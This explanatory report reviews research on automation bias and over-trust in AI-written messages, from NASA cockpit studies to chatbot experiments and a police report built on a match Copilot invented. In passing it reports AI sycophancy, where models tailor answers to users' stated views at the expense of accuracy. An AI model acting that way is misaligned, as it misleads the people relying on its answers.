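# Automation bias and over-trust in AI-generated messages

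## What automation bias is and how it reaches written messages

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s in pilots whose cockpit computers were rarely wrong. It is now relevant to anyone who works with text. People read answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and messages that others wrote with a chatbot's help, and they send replies that AI drafted for them. In each case, they can accept the text as it is or check it.

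In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, and cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Someone in the force had searched with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and the match it invented went unchecked into a report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, according to Firstpost. The report helped to justify a ban on Maccabi's supporters, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed "one individual doing one Google search". The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports both this statement and his later apology. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gathered about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. One interviewee called the match "an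 AI hallucination", meaning that an AI system had made it up. On 14 January 2026, Guildford confirmed in a letter quoted by Commsrisk that it came from Copilot.

It is unclear how closely the person using Copilot read its answer. But the mistake reached the meeting even though a quick look at either club's list of past matches would have exposed it.

### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias. *Automation bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. This can lead to commission errors, where a person does something wrong because the machine's output recommended it, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The phantom West Ham match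 was a commission error. If Copilot's answer had left out a real riot and the officer had therefore left it out too, that would have been an omission error, which would have been much harder to discover afterwards.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors in one simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were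 always right. The aid failed twelve times across 100 events. Six times it displayed nothing when it should have, and six times its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while those with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

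People usually cite these figures, and the abstract of the 1999 paper leads with the finding that students without the aid did better. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but across all 100 events students with the aid did better, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68. Based on Skitka's averages, the aid's users gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have vanished once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats every missed event as equally important, which may be reasonable for gauges in a laboratory but not for an engine fire.

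Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers triggered a false engine-fire message on the cockpit's alert display. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Aviation Today (2000) reported that nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

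In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two, told some that they must verify every recommendation, and added the word "Verify" to each message for some. None of this reduced omission or commission errors. Only a training session that explained both types of error had an effect. It lowered commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

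### Complacency, trust and reliance

Complacency, a related idea from the same field, means watching a machine too little because it seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, ties it to handling several tasks at once, when the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers dispute whether complacency is separate from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably. In her NASA report, Skitka weighed two explanations of commission errors. People may act without looking for other evidence, which is close to complacency, or they may notice contrary evidence and discount it in favour of the machine's.

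For written messages, the distinction between failing to check a source and disregarding what it says is more useful than the one between bias and complacency. A reader who never opens the source a chatbot cites needs a reason to open it, but another reminder to check will not help a reader who opens the source, sees that it does not match, and keeps the chatbot's version. We cannot tell from the button presses in Skitka's experiment which of the two her students were doing.

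Trust is also different from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust makes people more likely to rely on an agent, but workload, time pressure and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they do. For example, someone may doubt a chatbot's answer and send it on anyway because the deadline is in five minutes.

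Over-trust is the belief that an AI message is more reliable than it is. Over-reliance means acting on an AI message when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, because it requires knowing when the output is right. Romeo and Conti treat over-trust and over-reliance as one thing, and in ordinary speech they usually are, but Skitka's experiment with students is a good reason to separate them. In a questionnaire after their flights, the students put the aid's reliability at about 81% on average, when the true figure was 94%, yet they had followed most of its wrong recommendations. A few students may still have overestimated the aid, and the students gave their estimates after they had had a chance to see it fail. Even so, the experiment doesn't fit well with the idea that people follow machines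 simply because they think too highly of them. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds, because it suggests that the cause is too much faith in the machine and the remedy is more training, when several different mechanisms can produce the same error.

The opposite failure is neglecting automation when it would have helped. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse, and they call relying on automation too much misuse. (Misuse here doesn't mean malicious use, as it often does in discussions of AI.) They trace disuse mainly to false alarms, which happen when designers forget how rare real emergencies are. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers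 and lost much of the benefit. Any remedy for automation bias risks pushing people from misuse into disuse.

### From alarms to prose

The *International AI Safety Report* 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, treats the cockpit findings and newer findings on AI as one phenomenon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They conclude that it persists with new AI tools, citing evidence from medical diagnosis and everyday chatbot use. They add that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Long-term studies are scarce, and independent researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots.

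That is a reasonable reading, but a chatbot's answer differs from a cockpit alarm in ways that could make the bias stronger or weaker. A pilot has one claim to accept or reject when an alarm sounds. A page of prose may contain twenty claims, nineteen of them sound, and a reader can rightly judge the page good overall while missing the one that is wrong.

A chatbot can also explain why its answer should be correct, whereas the pilots had only the engine-fire message itself to weigh. The explanation may be as wrong as the answer. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Unlike a pilot facing an alarm, a reader can also ask follow-up questions, which sometimes reveal a mistake. But both answers come from the same system, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than the reading on a separate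 gauge. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems often produce answers that fit the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, so a reader who asks a leading question may get their own opinion back.

AI-generated messages also resemble messages from a person. Long before chatbots were common, Lee and See collected evidence that people respond to computers socially. For instance, dominant users preferred software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A 1967 definition of trust in their survey already covers the "word, promise or written communication of another". Readers have a lifetime of practice in judging people by how they write, and a chatbot's prose can lead them to judge a machine the same way.

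Prose has no visible sign of how reliable it is. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and that the gauges on the same screen were not. A chatbot's answer normally comes with no reliability figure, and its accuracy can change from one question to the next while the tone stays the same. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows real differences in capability, and an even tone gives readers very little basis for adjusting their trust. Sam Illingworth, an academic, asked the chatbot Claude to summarise a research paper. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops and had not looked at memory. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Illingworth explains that he noticed the error only because he had written the paper himself.

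Checking a chatbot's answer also takes more effort. The reader may have to find a document and read it, while the students only had to glance at the next panel, and many still failed to do so. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

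### Three situations and four views

People read AI-written text in three situations, and the Birmingham report involved two of them. In one, someone reads an AI's answer directly, as the officer who searched with Copilot did. This reader knows a machine wrote the text and can decide how much to believe it, much as the students could.

The Safety Advisory Group was reading a person's message written with AI, an example of what researchers call AI-mediated communication, in which AI writes, changes or suggests messages between people. The group had little reason to think about automation, since the chief constable was still denying any use of AI weeks later. Its members were reading police intelligence, so any trust they placed in the nonexistent match was trust in the police.

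The remaining situation is replying from an AI draft, a text that AI has written for a person to edit and send under their own name. The person reads the draft, then immediately becomes its author and answers for the result. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Lawyer Files ChatGPT's False Claims in Murder Appeal*, reports a similar case in which a New Mexico lawyer filed false claims generated by ChatGPT. The lawyer was held in contempt, sanctioned $5,000 and referred to disciplinary proceedings. A draft can also influence the opinions of the person using it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions the model suggested, both in their text and in what they believed afterwards.

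Researchers disagree about what mainly drives people's behaviour in these situations. Some think people stop checking once AI has answered, because a finished answer removes the reason to look further. Others blame the wording, which is so fluent and assured that even attentive readers take it for knowledge. A third group disagrees with both and thinks following AI is usually a sensible way to save effort, given how often the answers are right and how long they take to check. Still others doubt that there is much excess trust to explain, because people in their experiments rate a message lower as soon as they learn or suspect that AI wrote it.

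## The view that people stop checking once AI has answered

People usually check an answer because something about it bothers them. On this view, an AI's answer seldom does, because it comes quickly, looks complete and sounds sure. People therefore don't look for mistakes. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fullest case for this view in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it overrides both intuition and deliberate thought.

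Shaw and Nave's theory builds on the division in psychology between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. People answer many questions with System 1 and turn to System 2 when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that takes place in an AI. People can use System 3 to support or replace their own thinking. Shaw and Nave argue that people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative, and that this weakens the doubt that would otherwise make them deliberate.

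They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool but still directs the work. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a calculator takes over a specific piece of arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In surrender, he said, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred".

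Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice. The case for saving effort starts from the same premise. But they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave tested the theory in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but most people think the ball costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Many people have seen this puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave used reworded questions.

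Participants with AI access had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could use it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the wrong answer would have been 10 cents.

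Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory. About a third had no chatbot, and they answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where its answer was correct and 31.5% right where its answer was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

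People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their better average score justified only part of that difference. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the rest.

This is good evidence for the view because people could catch the mistake without an outside source. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a single addition is enough. A weakness of the design is that the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Suppose someone works out 10 cents, asks the chatbot to make sure, and reads "10 cents". That person checked, and the chatbot confirmed the mistake. Shaw and Nave count this as surrender, just as they do when someone never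 read the puzzle properly.

### Hurry, money and feedback

In Study 2, people who had only 30 seconds for each puzzle followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as the others did (72.3% and 74.6%). If people follow wrong answers because they have stopped deliberating, those with less time should have followed more. About half of the 485 participants had the time limit, and they did worse on the one puzzle everyone did without the chatbot, getting 32.6% right compared with 46.9% for the others. They didn't open the chatbot more often, though (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9%).

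Shaw and Nave see more support for their theory in an analysis that pools all three experiments. Under time pressure, people who received a wrong answer overruled it and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points less than without the pressure. However, the share who overruled the chatbot and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to solve the puzzles more than it increased their tendency to follow the chatbot. It also gave them a good reason to use the chatbot, since hurried people who used it at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, far more than anyone managed alone, although they got only 12.1% right when it was wrong.

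Study 3, with 450 people online, tested whether rewards and feedback would restore deliberation. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). So they had become more selective, since general suspicion of the chatbot would have made them follow fewer of its correct answers too.

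Wrong answers still lowered the paid group's accuracy. Participants got 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which one helped. Payment gives people a reason to think harder, but people also learn from feedback that this chatbot makes mistakes.

Across the three experiments combined, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. With payment and feedback, they followed it 57.9% of the time.

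### Who follows wrong answers most

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave measured three traits: trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with a two-minute test) and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). In the pooled analysis, they compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who overruled it and solved the puzzle. A person one standard deviation above average in trust had more than four times the odds of following the wrong answer. The odds were about half as high for a person one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and nearly two-thirds lower for a person one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence.

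None of this shows that the traits cause people to check or not. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. People with high fluid intelligence are better at the puzzles, so they would notice more of the chatbot's mistakes even if they were no more inclined to look for them. In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but once they had, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. Their advantage may have come from trying the puzzle themselves first.

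Other experiments support the role of thinking more than the role of trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting a chatbot's arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) uses a moral question rather than a factual one. Its footbridge dilemma asks whether to push one person to their death to save several others. Of 74 older adults, 30 reversed their judgment after an AI-generated counterargument. Those 30 had lower average scores on tests of vocabulary, general knowledge and reasoning, but attitudes to AI did not predict who reversed. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so a reversal wasn't necessarily a mistake, and some of the 30 may have found the argument good.

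### The disappearing "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge an answer can decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people did this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made it their main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In their five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer.

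The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. One question asked what pet a character called Asenath has in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The correct answer is a cat, but the model's answers included a falcon, a dove and a female capuchin monkey. Hardly anyone would think of a capuchin monkey on their own, so a person who gives that answer almost certainly got it from the AI. These questions therefore avoid the weakness in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

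In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about one request in ten. Study 1b replaced the live model with three recorded answers per question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. Studies 2 to 4 also used recorded answers and added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared next to the question without a request.

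| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
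| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

*Shares of all questions, from Marcoccia and colleagues. "I don't know" includes blank and meaningless answers.*

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, this means the AI did more than supply answers people lacked. Some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could have reached, for the AI's. Yet people with AI were more confident in Study 2, the only study that measured confidence. When no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

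Of the eighteen recorded AI answers, one was correct by the researchers' key (a green turtle), and another was close enough that a participant might have got credit for repeating it (a white football kit with blue trim, when the real one is white and red). Someone who copied every answer would have scored between about 6% and 11%. In the experiments without money, people with AI scored between 7% and 11%. This doesn't prove that they copied everything, but these averages show little sign of people correcting the AI from memory.

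Before Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the second prediction supported it. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments at every question, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it, and the two increases did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Money also made people ask for the AI's help less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. People with AI could evidently still hold back when they had a reason to, although they did so much less often than people without it.

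Holding back more often would have saved people money. At Study 3's rates, people with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

The loss of "I don't know" could be sensible delegation even though the AI was wrong, because participants had no way of knowing that someone had selected the questions to defeat it. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that the AI's errors rule out sensible delegation. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that number is anything like a probability, answering was consistent with their beliefs, and their mistake was being too confident. In this report's terms, the experiments show over-trust at least as clearly as they show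 a failure to check. They can't show directly whether anyone checked, because the researchers did not record whether participants looked elsewhere.

### A month of judging the news

People who let AI do their checking for long enough may get worse at it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publicised in June 2026, seemed to show this. The study followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, judged the same items again, and then judged new ones without help.

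The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong, so it was appropriate for people to rely on it. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

This decline is measured from the new items that people judged at the end of the first session, after they had already used the chatbot, though MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. Rani and colleagues also tested people at the start of each session, before any AI use, and consider that the cleaner measure of what people had learned. That measure fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be chance. The larger drop came straight after long conversations about four items, averaging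 nine turns per item, and the researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause. They describe no comparison group that did the same task without a chatbot, so the decline could also come from boredom with a task people had done before.

The study is weak evidence that AI makes people worse at spotting fake news. It better supports the smaller claim that people can get the right verdict from a chatbot many times without learning how to reach it. Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong judgment, but a month later they were no better on their own. About a quarter felt they were improving, according to MIT News. The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on their own judgment to accepting the chatbot's.

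### Is this more than automation bias?

Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, while cognitive surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating altogether. But the original definition of automation bias already covers a person who reads an answer and stops thinking. Following an error planted in a chatbot's answer is also a commission error, and Shaw and Nave's participants made such errors only somewhat more often than Skitka's students had.

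A better argument for a separate term is that people are now neglecting a different kind of check. Skitka's students could catch a mistake by glancing at a gauge, but catching one in a reasoning puzzle requires doing the reasoning, so someone who doesn't check hasn't done the task either. Shaw and Nave also claim that people come to regard the AI's reasoning as their own. This would add to the concept of automation bias, and it would matter for anyone who has to defend a decision afterwards.

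The researchers' evidence for it is indirect. Higher confidence could mean that people adopted the answer as their own, but it could equally mean that they thought the chatbot was probably right. The researchers' test for telling surrender from offloading also depends on whether people solved the puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, the researchers counted following it as surrender, and overruling it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Two people may have thought equally hard and been classified differently because one was better at puzzles.

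Other researchers have used the term "cognitive surrender" without settling whether it differs from automation bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, adopts Shaw and Nave's distinction and presents surrender as an especially consequential form of reliance on AI. Marcoccia and colleagues call cognitive surrender the closest idea to their own concern, but they also connect their results to automation bias. They note that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance in earlier work, much as money did in their own study. For now, the simplest reading is that Shaw and Nave found automation bias in a task where people could check the AI's answers only by thinking for themselves.

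### When the AI is usually right

Shaw and Nave's chatbot got about half of the puzzles wrong because they had instructed it to, and a current model would otherwise rarely miss one. Current models can also answer most of the film questions, which Marcoccia and colleagues put to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. The only question that all three got wrong was about the car that a woman called Monica drives in an Italian comedy.

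If people had copied a newer model's answers in the same way and never said "I don't know", most of their answers would have been correct. People without AI got only 27% or 28% of the film questions right when no money was at stake, so following the AI would have made them more accurate. We can therefore learn very little from the experiments about how much harm people come to by following AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues say that they weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. The experiments also don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

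The experiments can show how people respond when they meet a wrong answer. A more reliable AI could make that response worse, since people have less reason to expect a mistake. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was really OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For some, the adviser was right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer to a question they had been unsure about. Of the 24 students in this group, 96% accepted the false answer. The sample was small, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, but the result suggests that people are poorly prepared for a mistake by an adviser with a good record.

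People learned to tell a reliable adviser from one that was always wrong only when they received feedback. With feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Outside a laboratory, nobody marks a chatbot's answers as they come in. Immediate feedback may also explain much of the effect that Shaw and Nave credit to renewed deliberation in their Study 3.

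The question about Monica's car is probably closer to what people now face, which is a wrong answer among several good ones. She drives a Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT said she rides a scooter, Gemini said she takes the bus, and Claude named a different Toyota and cited an online database of cars in films. Anyone who had asked two of them would have seen that at least one was wrong. But someone who had just received good answers to the other questions would have had little reason to ask a second chatbot.

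Jones and colleagues' third experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that an available answer is enough to make people stop searching. Some people had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a line stating which answer the AI said was correct. Both groups had an answer and could have stopped there, but the conversations changed people's minds substantially more often, so the AI's arguments must have had an effect of their own.

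## The view that the wording of AI messages misleads readers

Someone can read an AI's answer carefully and still be misled if they judge it by features that have little to do with whether it is true. On this view, readers do evaluate the answer, but they believe it more when it is clear, detailed, confidently worded, friendly or in line with what they already think. This would explain why the AI's arguments, and not only its verdict, changed people's minds in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

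Some of these features used to be better guides. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a costly signal, which people can trust because it is hard to fake. Before chatbots, polished prose about quantum computing usually took education and editing, so polish was an imperfect sign that the writer knew the subject. A chatbot produces the same polish with almost no effort, whether or not the content is right. Readers who still treat polish as a costly signal fall into what Zhang and colleagues call the "fluency trap".

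The history is plausible, but the view also depends on these features raising belief regardless of content. There is good evidence that length and confident tone do this, but surprisingly little that fluency does.

### Fluency

Fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that stood out, such as blue and red, and others in paler colours, such as yellow. Students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones true more often. Colour is irrelevant to geography, so ease of reading seems to have made the difference. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

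Repetition has a much larger effect, about half a standard deviation in Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies. People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, even if it is false, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the usual explanation is that repetition makes the statement easier to process, and people take ease as a sign of truth. But people also tend to like familiar things more, and most of the studies did not test whether repetition affects judgments of truth in particular. A chatbot's answer is usually new to its reader, so the findings on repetition apply to it only if ease of reading, rather than familiarity, produces the effect.

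Changing the colour of text can make a statement easier to read without making it more familiar, but the effect of colour on truth judgments hasn't held up well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with high-contrast and low-contrast text. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge those statements true. After combining their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

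Readers can also learn to interpret fluency differently. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants first went through a learning phase in which statements that were easy to process tended to be false. Afterwards, they treated ease as a sign of falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, found this reversal harder to produce when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. In principle, people who keep meeting fluent mistakes could stop trusting fluency, but only if they found out that what they had read was wrong.

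Relying on fluency is not always an error, as a reviewer of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) pointed out. Text that is coherent, or that fits what a reader already knows, is easier to process, so ease is often a legitimate sign of truth. People go wrong when the ease comes from something incidental, such as a legible font, and they don't realise it. A chatbot's polish could be incidental in the same way.

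Zhang and colleagues wrote false AI-style summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing to match true ones in length, tone and apparent scholarship. One dated the start of silk production to the reign of Emperor Xianmu of the Hua Dynasty, neither of which existed. The experiment mainly tested a display of how many claims had sources, but each of the 81 participants also read one summary without the display or any label. On a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), they rated these summaries 6.28 on average when false and 5.78 when true, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

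People evidently couldn't tell true summaries from false ones, but every summary was polished, so the experiment can't show that polish raised anyone's belief. The researchers had excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, so the rest had little besides the wording to go on. The comparison is also rough because the true summary without a display was always about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha, and some readers may find quantum computing harder to believe. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, which looks more like uncertainty than trust.

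A larger experiment did compare clearer text with less clear text, and its result doesn't favour the fluency explanation. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people four encyclopedia entries, two from Wikipedia and two by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. People found ChatGPT's entries clearer and more engaging but did not rate them as more competent or more trustworthy. The researchers found no major errors in ChatGPT's entries, so the experiment couldn't test whether clear writing leads people to believe such errors. Still, if clarity alone made people believe a text, they should have rated the clearer entries as more trustworthy.

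AI text isn't always easier to read than human writing. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared articles by people and by AI language models. The models' articles were harder to read and slightly less certain in tone.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from an AI's explanation whether its answer is right. Each of the 301 participants in their two main experiments saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

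The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it had internally assigned to its answer. Participants never saw that number. The comparison gave two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match the model's true accuracy. To measure it, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If people are 90% confident on average in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30.
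- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
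|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

*Figures from Steyvers and colleagues, for explanations in the models' usual style. A lower calibration error is better, and so is a higher discrimination score.*

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from believing the models too much. For GPT-4o's trivia answers, the calibration gap almost disappeared, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three. People's overall trust in those answers was roughly right, but they trusted the wrong ones nearly as readily as the right ones.

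Some of the apparent over-trust may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were chosen from. A participant who expected GPT-4o's usual accuracy would have seemed to over-trust it. But the selection barely changed PaLM 2's accuracy (50% compared with 51%), and people still overestimated it badly.

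In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Depending on the model, long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation and gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People were most confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation and least confident when it came with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

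When explanations were longer, these readers' confidence didn't rise more for right answers than for wrong ones, as it would have if they had been able to use the extra reasons that a longer explanation usually contains. Most of them didn't know enough to use those reasons. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it.

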